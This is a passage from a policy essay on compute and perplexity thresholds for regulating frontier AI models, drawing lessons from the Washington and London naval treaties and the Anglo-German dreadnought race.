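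Later counts fit the forecast for 10^25 FLOP well. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models above that level. Kumar and Manning forecast 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, or about 34 in mid-2025 if the rise is steady. But Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models were above the level, so the true number may have been higher. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP is harder to check because only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above that level, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

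Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) independently predicted about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. It predicted more than 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 in its cautious scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which misses many smaller models and included only 156 of at least 324 that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. For thresholds far below the frontier, the forecasts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

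The number of models above the threshold matters because regulators have to oversee them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement was due to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 77 models above the threshold at the end of 2026, each person would oversee about two. The workload could be lighter, since the Act doesn't apply to models available only outside the EU, or heavier, since it may apply to companies that modify other developers' models. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could hire more staff and ease the duties on less risky models, or exclude some models. California's revenue test is one way to focus on the largest developers without changing the compute threshold.

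### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Kumar and Manning's threshold tied to the frontier would adjust automatically. Every three months, a regulator would look up the largest model trained so far. Any developer that trained a model at least a tenth that size during the next three months would have additional reporting or transparency duties.

A threshold tied to the largest training run catches a roughly constant number of models because growth in total compute cancels out. Suppose the largest run uses 16 percent of a year's training compute, about the median that Kumar and Manning assume, and models within a factor of ten of the largest run average two-fifths its size. These models use 90 percent of the compute, so there are 0.9/(0.16 × 0.4), or about 14, of them, whether the world's total is 10^27 FLOP or 10^30.

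The result depends on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run took half of all training compute, the same calculation would give four or five models, and if it took 5 percent, it would give 45. Kumar and Manning draw this share from the same range every year from 2025 to 2028, so their forecast is stable partly by assumption. The actual number of models in the band was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. This number is still much steadier than the number above a fixed threshold, and a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

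The drawback of a moving threshold is that it can stop covering models that are still just as dangerous. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest released model with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the record would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok-3 would have raised it about ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on the list with compute estimates, 19 are below that level, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

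A regulator could keep existing models under the rules that applied when their developers trained them, as Kumar and Manning's design seems to allow. But a developer could then train a new model with as much compute as GPT-4o and have no additional duties, even though better algorithms would probably make the new model more capable.

Algorithmic progress and the growth of training runs therefore compound. A threshold meant to catch a constant level of capability has to fall about threefold a year, while one tied to the largest training run rises with the record, which Epoch AI expects to grow 4.6-fold a year. If both started at 10^25 FLOP, the first would be at about 4 × 10^23 after three years and the second at about 10^27. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss some models with the original level of capability, but far fewer than the threshold tied to the frontier.

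Kumar and Manning say the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. If the main worry is new abilities that nobody has studied, it makes sense to concentrate on the largest models. That reasoning doesn't apply to help with weapons, because a model that can give a novice substantial help is just as useful to them after another company trains one ten times larger. By late 2025, according to MIRI, AI companies were saying that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices such help with biological and chemical weapons. Better defences might reduce the danger over time, but nothing guarantees that they will improve as fast as the largest training runs grow.

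A relative threshold is less affected by some of the counting problems. If every developer moved half of its training compute into forms that regulators don't count, every model's measured compute would halve, including the largest model's. A threshold at a tenth of the record would still select the same models, whereas a fixed one would miss some. This advantage depends on developers moving similar shares. A company that distils a small model from a very large one could avoid a fixed threshold if regulators didn't count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. Under a relative threshold, the teacher could also raise the limit, making it easier for the student to stay below it.

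A threshold tied to the record also depends on the leading laboratory's compute figure, which is often secret. Epoch AI gives no estimate for 8 of the 33 models on its list, and its estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing the threshold every quarter. The record would still have to include models that companies use internally and never release, or the threshold would lag behind the true frontier.

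Ranking models by training compute doesn't require choosing a fraction of the record. Epoch AI's database defines frontier models as those that were in the top five by training compute when they came out. A law could use the same definition, but the number of regulated models would then depend on the pace of the race. Every release enters the top five if each is larger than the last, but few do once growth stalls.

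### A fixed limit on perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes the proposal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

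The simplest perplexity limit is a fixed minimum, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of a FLOP limit. A developer with a better pre-training algorithm would reach the minimum with less compute, but couldn't lawfully go below it. Perplexity also falls gradually during training, so a developer could stop a run at the limit and avoid crossing it unknowingly.

Reasoning training would remain outside the limit, as Pachocki acknowledges. Larsen and colleagues think later training alone could plausibly turn today's pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also worry about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

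Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway because companies could amend an imperfect standard later. Their main reservation is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit prevented them from using. If a company broke the agreement or the limit was relaxed, the company could use all of those discoveries at once and quickly return to something close to its original path. They would therefore prefer to limit research on pre-training algorithms as well, much as MIRI's draft does alongside its FLOP limit.

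## The Washington and London naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known ratio agreement between rival powers. It limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy for almost fifteen years. The negotiators bargained over a relative limit, the 5:5:3 ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan that people usually remember, but wrote it into the treaty as fixed tonnages.

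### The building race after 1918

The First World War eliminated the German fleet, but the winners kept planning new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). According to Roger Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain laid down the huge battlecruiser *Hood*, the Japanese parliament voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress approved the largest naval expansion in American history. The American programme dated from 1916, and in 1919 President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to double it.

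None of the three could easily afford this. British output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023), and the popular press attacked spending on warships. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, notes that Congress rejected Wilson's second programme, slowed the first and then voted overwhelmingly for a disarmament conference.

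British and Japanese leaders still feared what the Americans could build. Austen Chamberlain, Britain's finance minister, expected the United States to "outstrip us in the race". Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese navy, said of competing with the Americans, "we are simply not up to it". President Warren Harding meant to use that fear. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, and that the United States would race if they didn't agree.

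### Stopping at existing strength

Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing which ships each navy should scrap. His reasoning, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), resembles Richardson's equations. "One program inevitably leads to another," he said, and he thought the competition could not be regulated in practice while it continued. He therefore wanted the three main naval powers to stop roughly where they were, scrap their unfinished ships and many of their older ones, and build no capital ships for at least ten years.

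Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) gives the tonnage Hughes proposed to eliminate and the tonnage the three countries eventually gave up.

| Country | New ships in the proposal | Older ships in the proposal | Tons in the proposal | Tons given up under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,000 | 591,000 |
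| Japan | 7, plus 8 not yet begun | 10 | 449,000 | 415,000 |

Historians usually count 66 ships, which seems to leave out Britain's four new battlecruisers and the eight Japanese ships that existed only as plans. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) describes the proposal as destroying over half of the capital-ship tonnage that the three navies had built or were building.

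The Americans offered the most because they had the most under construction. They had already spent more than $330 million on their 15 new ships, some of which were over 60 percent complete. Britain mainly offered old ships.

### A ratio written in tons

The five powers signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Histories often give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The 1.75 fits Hughes's original total of 500,000 tons for the largest navies, but under the final figures it should be about 1.67, because France and Italy were each allowed exactly a third of the American tonnage.

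The treaty also limited total aircraft carrier tonnage, to 135,000 tons each for the two largest navies, 81,000 for Japan and 60,000 each for France and Italy. No capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could lay down a capital ship until November 1931, and after that only to replace one that was reaching the age of twenty. A similar agreement on compute would cap each country's stock of chips and the size of any one cluster, and would ban almost all purchases of new chips for ten years.

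The totals applied to replacement tonnage, so they didn't bind every country immediately. Britain could keep about 559,000 tons of ships, and France about 221,000 metric tons, until those ships were due for replacement.

The treaties set fixed allowances in tons, so one country's building didn't change another country's limit. Hoffman reports that in 1936 Japan had 79,000 tons of carriers, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its limit of 135,000. If Japan had instead been capped at 60 percent of the actual American tonnage, it could have had about 51,000 tons at most. Japan's admirals would also have had a reason to welcome American shipbuilding, because it would have raised their own limit.

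The ratio did affect the negotiations. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship of 33,800 tons, and Japan insisted on keeping it. In the compromise that Naval Gazing (2018) describes, the United States completed two more ships and Britain received permission to build two. The American and British ceilings rose from 500,000 to 525,000 tons and the Japanese one from 300,000 to 315,000. Keeping one Japanese ship raised the combined limit by 65,000 tons without changing the ratio. If the treaty had set only a ratio, nothing in it would have prevented another such increase.

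Hughes chose tonnage because his naval experts thought it a fair measure of relative strength. Countries measured displacement differently, so the treaty defined tonnage as the displacement of a ship fully manned and equipped for war but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. The treaty set up no inspectorate, but governments had to tell one another when they authorised, laid down and completed each replacement ship, and how large it was.

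### Sixty percent and the Pacific bases

Japan's naval planners wanted a fleet at least 70 percent as strong as America's, and the United States insisted on 60 percent. With an rs of 7/6, no pair of fleets could satisfy both demands. In a State Department telegram of November 1921, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes argued that the existing ratio of American to Japanese strength was closer to 10 to 5, so 10 to 6 was already generous. He thought any higher figure for Japan based on "general assumptions of national needs" would lead straight back to competitive building.

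The American and Japanese navies both expected a war between them to end in one great battle in the Pacific, and Japan's strategists doubted that they could win it with a fleet 60 percent the size of the American one. In return for accepting that ratio, Katō Tomosaburō asked the United States and Britain not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. An American fleet arriving there would then have nowhere nearby to repair and resupply. State Department officials who later searched the conference minutes traced the idea to a private talk between Katō and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, on 1 December.

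A few days later the American ambassador reported from Tokyo that Japan's foreign minister would yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific settlement. According to the telegram, *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, the emperor's Privy Council understood that Japan would not insist on 70 percent.

The final treaty froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa, but not Hawaii or Japan's home islands. Hughes gave up little he expected to get, because he believed Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. The negotiators had resolved incompatible demands about the ratio by restricting bases, which changed how much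 advantage the ratio would give in a war.

Hughes also knew roughly how far Japan would go. Herbert Yardley's "Black Chamber", a codebreaking bureau funded by the State Department and the army, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*. Some set out the lowest ratio Japan would accept. A history of interwar codebreaking by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says that the intercepts helped the negotiators push Japan down to 60 percent. It adds that the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's fallback position, and that Britain and the United States might have secured the ratio without the intercepts because they were in a strong position and both wanted it.

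### Competition moves to cruisers

Hughes had wanted to apply 5:5:3 to smaller warships too. He proposed limits of 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines each for the United States and Britain, and 270,000 and 54,000 tons for Japan. The treaty left these totals out. It limited each ship other than capital ships and carriers to 10,000 tons and guns no larger than 8 inches, but let countries build as many as they liked.

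The navies soon wanted cruisers right at that limit. In 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended building 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Congress authorised eight but at first funded only two. The treaty had not capped total cruiser tonnage, and Japan built faster. By 1927, Hoffman says, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, while the United States had 155,000. According to Dingman, Britain started nearly twice as much new warship tonnage in the years after the treaty as the other two countries combined. The NSA's history estimates that the real balance between Britain, the United States and Japan slid almost to 5:4:3, because the Americans were unwilling to pay for the ships they were allowed.

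Cruisers made up for only part of what the treaty had stopped. Japan's 214,000 tons of cruisers were about half the 415,000 tons of capital ships it gave up, although many of those were old. It had also planned eight more capital ships that it never began. Some of the cruisers would presumably have been built even without a treaty.

Carriers were a different kind of substitute for battleships. The treaty let each country convert two capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them, and both the United States and Japan did so. Hoffman found that the US Navy's general board put carriers last in its budget requests and modernising battleships first. Yet the limit on battleships had pushed all three navies towards carriers, which proved far more useful in the Second World War.

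At Geneva in 1927, the three powers tried to extend the limits to smaller ships. Britain was willing to apply 5:5:3 to cruisers, but at a total so high that no American government would pay to match it. The Americans also wanted equality with Britain, but at a level they could afford, which would have meant a smaller British fleet. Japan wanted 70 percent. The conference failed, with Britain and the United States agreed on their ratio to each other but not on its level.

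### The London treaty of 1930

The Depression made another agreement attractive because the Washington schedule required expensive battleship replacement to begin in 1931. At London in 1930, the three largest naval powers postponed it by agreeing not to build new capital ships through 1936 (the treaty's text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Britain also agreed to scrap five old capital ships, the United States three and Japan one.

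Cruisers were the main difficulty. The American delegation first demanded 21 heavy cruisers, defined as those with 8-inch guns, while Britain wanted the Americans to have 15. British officials could accept 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. They expected that if the Americans insisted on more than 18, Japan would demand more than 12, and Britain would then have to raise its own requirement. Because each navy's target depended on the others', a few extra American ships could have caused the conference to fail.

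The negotiators worked around the dispute over 60 or 70 percent by delaying some American ships. Japan's limit for heavy cruisers was little more than 60 percent of the American tonnage, but the United States promised to delay its last three, so Japan would have 72.2 percent in 1935 and its share would fall only afterwards. Japan also received 69.75 percent for all smaller warships together and parity in submarines. Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, had devised the delay and quietly suggested it to the Japanese. He knew that the government in Tokyo wanted a deal because British codebreakers were reading every delegation's telegrams.

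The treaty generally capped fleets at their existing levels instead of cutting them. The caps still slowed Japan, whose naval building programmes fell to postwar lows in 1930 and 1931, under a government that also wanted to save money. But the compromise provided for another conference in 1935, just as Japan's share of heavy cruisers was about to decline.

### Resentment and withdrawal

The Washington treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of American strength, which was more than it could have expected in a race. Hoffman calculates that Japan would have had about 55 percent without the treaty, and according to the NSA's history, its relative strength would have fallen dramatically if building had continued. Many Japanese naval officers still saw the ratio as an injury. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji reacted to it by swearing that "war with America starts today!" After Katō Tomosaburō, the treaty's main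 Japanese supporter, died in 1923, Katō Kanji built up a faction that wanted at least 70 percent.

In March 1930, Castle, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported the Japanese navy's view that Japan had already made its concession by accepting 70 percent instead of parity. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to overrule the admirals. Six weeks after he won final approval for the London treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. Katō Kanji's allies then drove supporters of the treaties out of influential posts.

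By 1934 the Japanese government was asking for naval equality. Its ambassador in Washington, Saito Hirosi, called the ratio system inappropriate in a speech that November and proposed a "common upper limit for all navies", according to a newspaper report archived on Papers Past. This fixed limit would have allowed the weaker side to catch up. The United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and its delegates walked out of the second London conference on 15 January 1936. The Washington limits expired at the end of that year.

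Dingman thinks years of negotiation had turned naval strength into a measure of status as well as safety. An unequal ratio adds to this difficulty, because the government with the smaller share publicly accepts a lower rank. Domestic opponents can attack the ratio even when it is favourable, as Japan's admirals did for over a decade.

In 1936 the countries that stayed in the second London conference, the United States, Britain and France, gave up on ratios and signed a treaty that limited each type of ship but set no national totals. The text, held by the National Library of New Zealand, keeps the 35,000-ton limit for capital ships and lowers the limit on their guns to 14 inches, unless another signatory of the Washington treaty stayed out. The parties also had to tell one another about their building programmes in advance. A limit on individual ships, like a cap on each training run, couldn't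 bound the total. Britain had already made a separate agreement with Germany in 1935, based on a percentage.

### Did the treaties stop a race?

Maurer and Maurer credit the Washington treaty with curtailing a costly competition, and the evidence is strong for battleships, since Japan completed none for fifteen years. But Hoffman's account of Congress suggests that the Americans would not have built much anyway. Naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level, but that level was a wartime peak, and budgets were already shrinking before the conference. The treaty probably saved the United States less money than the number of scrapped ships implies. Its larger effect may have been to reassure Britain and Japan that a future Congress wouldn't change its mind, so that they could cancel ships too. Takahashi Korekiyo, Japan's prime minister, told parliament that the conference would allow lower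 military spending and "a little surplus for the future".

Krepon is more sceptical, calling the building holiday a fiction because competition continued in heavy cruisers and submarines. Competition did shift to other ships, but a 10,000-ton cruiser was much smaller than a 35,000-ton battleship, and the London treaty later limited cruisers as well. It seems fairer to describe the result as a smaller race in other ships than to say that the treaty had no effect.

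Other critics think the treaties weakened the countries that obeyed them. Samuel Eliot Morison, a historian of the US Navy in the Second World War, argued that they left Guam and the Philippines defenceless. The limit on bases partly supports this, although Congress spent almost nothing even on fortifying Hawaii, which the treaty allowed. Between 1923 and 1932 Congress also authorised fewer ships than the treaties permitted. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion. In 1936 the United States still didn't plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942.

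Dingman reports that historians now mostly agree the treaties reduced spending and tension in the 1920s but did not end the rivalry between naval professionals. He also says the treaties had a surprising effect on the later war. American admirals, short of money, battleships and bases, became more inventive with carriers and submarines, while Japan's leaders concentrated on the ratio and the decisive battle and neglected intelligence and defence against submarines.

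### The treaty as a warning about AI

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* in 2026, before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The paper uses the Washington treaty to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreement. It says that Japan left the treaty and built freely, while the other signatories had navies organised around limits that Japan no longer recognised. R Street expects an AI agreement to favour whichever side defects, and says that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage".

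The naval history supports only part of R Street's argument. The Washington treaty required Japan to give two years' notice before leaving, and one party's withdrawal ended the treaty for all. Japan began designing its *Yamato* battleships in 1934 but laid down the first in 1937, after the limits had expired. At 72,000 tons, each was about twice the treaty maximum. The United States could also have built ships of that size but chose ones that fitted through the Panama Canal. The argument fits the 1936 treaty better, because that treaty's signatories accepted limits on ship size that Japan rejected.

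The complaint about slow reactions also has some merit. According to Maurer and Maurer, Franklin Roosevelt's government at first responded to Japan's departure with restraint, hoping to bring it back to negotiations. When the Americans finally ordered a massive fleet in the late 1930s, Japan's leaders decided to use their head start before they lost it. A treaty can provide warning that a race is about to resume, but the other parties still have to act on that warning.

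R Street supports its point about tonnage by saying that no count of a model's parameters tracks its capability. Most proposals for limiting compute would count chips or operations instead. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, suggests monitoring compute continuously through electricity use, chip tracking and cloud services, with on-site inspections as a backstop. In its study of past arms control, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other directly.

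The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects to the whole comparison. It says that counting and capping suit weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete for its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and talent. Battleships also depended on industrial capacity, which is why Britain and Japan feared an American programme. But Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because countries could readily adapt certain commercial planes for military use. AI chips also have civilian uses, which makes them much closer to those planes than to battleships.

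### Ships and chips

Battleships were hard to hide because they spent years in shipyards, and other governments could count the hulls even if they didn't trust the official figures. The details were easier to conceal. Japan understated the displacement of some cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, almost a third of the legal maximum, and kept the guns and armour of the *Yamato* class secret. The United States exceeded the limit by 3,000 tons on each of two carriers. Hoffman judges that errors of this size made little difference to the outcome of battles. Estimates of chip production can be much further apart, and those of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. A country can also move or hide small batches of chips in a way that it never could with ships.

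Breaches were less urgent because ships took years to build. The Washington treaty let a country start building a replacement seventeen years after completing the old ship and put it into service after twenty, which allowed about three years for construction. A rival that noticed the construction could start its own ship long before the first one was ready. The world's raw AI compute, by contrast, grew 2.6-fold in one year by Li's measure. At that rate, it would grow almost sevenfold during a two-year notice period like Japan's.

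Technology also changed slowly enough for the naval limits to keep much of their meaning. The treaty was designed around capital ships serving for twenty years, and it provided for a conference on technical developments after eight. Carriers and aircraft eventually undermined battleship tonnage as a measure of strength, but that took most of two decades. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), in a later article, describes AI as "improving faster than any diplomatic process can track". If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the same stock of chips would provide more than 6,000 times as much effective compute by an eight-year review.

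## Ratios that moved with a rival's fleet: Britain and Germany, 1889 to 1939

The Washington and London treaties turned ratios into fixed tonnages. Britain and Germany twice used ratios without fixing tonnages. Before 1914, Britain set its own warship building as a multiple of its rivals', and in 1935 it agreed to a cap on the German fleet that could rise with the size of the British fleet.

### From two rivals to one

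In 1889 Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act, which paid for ten new battleships and formally adopted the two-power standard. Under this standard, Britain would keep at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, which were then the French and the Russian. Britain set this goal itself, and no other country had agreed to it.

The standard worked only while the second and third navies were similar in size and likely to be allies. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, told the House of Commons on 18 March 1912 that a standard based on two European powers would leave Britain far too weak against Germany, which by then had the strongest navy on the Continent (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*). To justify enough ships, people had started counting the United States as one of the two powers, which Churchill thought made the standard much less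 sensible. The Admiralty had already begun to measure Britain's navy against Germany's alone.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much more powerful than earlier ones that navies named the new type after it. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that it made all previous designs obsolete, including Britain's own, and so wiped out the British lead. Both countries had to start again from almost nothing.

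Germany's 1906 navy law provided for three large ships a year, and its 1908 law raised this to four a year for the next four years (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Britain's Parliament approved only two for 1908–09, then eight for 1909–10 amid a public scare that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Britain would have cancelled four of the eight if Germany had agreed to negotiate an end to the race. Britain had started all eight by May 1910. The government told Parliament that the 1911–12 programme had five (Hansard, 1912).

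### Sixteen ships to ten

Churchill disclosed in March 1912 that the Admiralty had been aiming for 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany. He also announced what Britain would build over the next six years under different German programmes. The existing German law provided for two ships a year, but he expected an amendment to add two more over the six years.

| Year | Germany, existing law | Britain's response | Germany, amended law | Britain's response |
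|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–13 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1913–14 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1914–15 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1915–16 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1916–17 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1917–18 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 21 | 14 | 25 |

Britain would build two ships for each one that Germany added, so if Germany added three instead of two, the British total would be 27. For these programmes, the British total is three less than twice the German total. The more Germany built, the closer the ratio of new ships would come to two to one. The 60 percent figure therefore understates how strongly Britain planned to react.

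Churchill thought 16 to 10 was enough for dreadnoughts only because Britain had a larger lead in older battleships, which would still be useful in a war. As those ships aged, he said, the ratio for new ships would have to rise. He later suggested it might reach two to one.

He also warned against relying on percentages. In a war, he said, navies measure their strength "not as in peace by comparison, but by subtraction". If the two sides lost ships one for one, a fleet of 16 fighting a fleet of 10 would have 6 left, and a fleet of 32 fighting a fleet of 20 would have 12. By this reasoning, the stronger country gains when both fleets double, even though the ratio stays the same.

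### How far apart were the two goals?

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, wanted two capital ships for every three British ones. Bönker explains that this ratio would have given Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Tirpitz thought the threat would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power.

Britain's target was r = 1.6 times the German fleet, and Germany's was s = 2/3 of the British fleet, so rs is about 1.07. This is just above 1, so by the condition from the race models, no pair of fleets could satisfy both countries. Each round of building would add about 7 percent to both fleets. Churchill put the time from designing a ship to completing it at nearly three years. If each round took that long, the fleets would double in about 30 years.

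The actual race was much faster. Bönker counts 45 British and 26 German dreadnoughts, built or under construction, when war began in 1914, eight years after the first dreadnought. The small conflict between the two ratios can't explain that growth. Most of it probably came from both countries replacing fleets that the new type had made obsolete, and that replacement would belong in the constants g and h in Richardson's equations.

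The demands moved closer together. In April 1909, according to Weapons and Warfare, Britain would have accepted a 60 percent lead, but Tirpitz would concede only four British ships to three German ones. These positions give an rs of 1.2. In February 1913, Tirpitz told the budget committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he had no objection to a ratio of 16 to 10, which gives an rs of exactly 1.

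The committee met in private, and newspapers made more of the statement than it justified. A typescript of the speech, held at the Churchill Archives Centre (1913), is dated 6 February, almost eleven months after Churchill announced the standard. The agency summary in The Spectator says only that the ratio was acceptable "for the next few years". But The New York Times' *Germany Accepts British Fleet Ratio* (1913) reported that one Berlin newspaper treated the speech as an announcement that the two governments had already reached a deal.

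Tirpitz and Churchill counted different ships in their ratios. In The New York Times' *British Navy Ratio Not Quite Germany's* (1913), Tirpitz compares eight British squadrons with five German ones, at eight ships to a squadron. His ratio covered the whole battle fleet, old ships and new, while Churchill's covered only dreadnoughts.

Even the ratio of dreadnoughts depended on which ships were counted. In March 1913, in Hansard's *Mr Churchill's Statement*, Churchill told Parliament that Germany's total was 23. He put Britain's at 34 to 42, depending on whether he included two borderline older ships and those that British colonies and dominions had paid for or might pay for. The ratio was therefore between about 15 and 18 to ten. Churchill insisted that several of the dominion ships were additional to the 60 percent standard. Two German naval writers argued in New Zealand Times' *Naval Affairs*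 (1913) that the dominion ships should count, and that Germany therefore needed three more ships to keep its ratio of ten to sixteen.

### Why no agreement followed

An rs of 1 left no room for disagreements of this kind. Tirpitz had accepted 16 to 10 as a ratio for the whole fleet, but Churchill treated it as a temporary minimum for part of the fleet and already planned to exceed it. His programme of 25 ships against 14 was a ratio of about 18 to 10. Multiplying that ratio by the German share Tirpitz had accepted, 10 to 16, gives an rs of 1.12. A British standard of two to one would give 1.25.

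The political terms were harder to reconcile. In February 1912 Britain's war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war and support German claims to more colonies, while Britain mainly wanted Germany to build fewer ships. Britain wouldn't promise neutrality. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, attributes the failure to opposing aims, since British leaders wanted to remove the threat from the German fleet and Germany wanted a powerful one. Bönker adds that Tirpitz could block any deal that Germany's chancellors favoured.

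In his March 1912 speech, Churchill tried to avoid negotiation by proposing a "holiday" for 1913, in which Germany would skip its three ships and Britain would skip five. Neither side would have to sign anything, and he estimated that Germany would save £6–7 million. A year later, with the German ships already approved, he repeated the offer for 1914 or 1915.

The relative size of the fleets gave Germany a reason to be interested in a pause. Churchill's lowest count put Britain about 48 percent ahead in dreadnoughts, and another year of building at five to three would have increased that lead slightly. But a pause would have interrupted Tirpitz's fleet program, which depended on laws that fixed construction years in advance. Each country also had shipyards that wanted orders and political parties that treated the navy as a matter of national pride. Churchill acknowledged that France, Russia,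 Austria and Italy would probably have to be involved too.

Historians disagree about whether Churchill meant the offer. Bönker says that talk of naval holidays served only as propaganda, but the International Churchill Society (2015) quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that "probably only Churchill took it seriously" and cites the German ambassador in London, who reported home that Churchill was entirely serious. The society notes that Britain's opposition, much of its press and its foreign-policy officials were against the idea, so Britain might not have agreed to a holiday even if the German government had been interested.

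### Did the announced ratio restrain Germany?

Churchill hoped that publishing Britain's planned response would remove Germany's reason to build. Germany would gain nothing from an extra ship if it knew Britain would build two in reply, and it could stop building without losing ground because Britain had promised to match cuts as well. He called the German plans the "programme of causation" and the British ones the "programme of consequence".

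The Reichstag passed the amended law even though Churchill had already announced the two-for-one response. Churchill blamed the law for a wider reaction, in which Malaya and Canada offered ships. He expected the British Empire to start nine capital ships in 1913 against Germany's three. The German writers who wanted three more ships then cited the dominion ships and the 16 to 10 ratio, treating this British standard as a measure of what Germany was owed.

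The case for deterrence is that Germany afterwards passed no further increase before the war, and Tirpitz stopped objecting to the ratio. Bönker thinks Britain had effectively won the race almost as soon as it started, since its new taxes showed that it could outspend Germany. A growing number of German critics concluded that the army should come first. But Bönker's argument depends on British money and ships, and Germany might have reached the same conclusion even if Churchill had never announced a ratio. German building also fell from four ships a year to two, but the law already provided for that, so it isn't evidence of deterrence.

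Some historians doubt that Britain was reacting mainly to Germany. Bönker reports that scholars of German policy still stress how serious the German challenge was, but many historians of the Royal Navy now play it down and emphasise Britain's worldwide commitments. Until well after 1906, France and Russia influenced British building more than Germany did. If those historians are right, Richardson's equations would exaggerate Britain's response to German ships, and the 60 percent standard may partly have been a convenient way of explaining the fleet to Parliament, when Britain wanted it for several reasons.

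### Thirty-five percent

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines and limited its navy to six armoured ships of 10,000 tons each, six light cruisers and 24 smaller warships, or about 108,000 tons altogether. By 1935 Hitler's government was openly breaking the treaty and had started building submarines. It offered to limit its navy to 35 percent of Britain's, and the British cabinet accepted quickly because it feared Hitler would withdraw the offer and build more.

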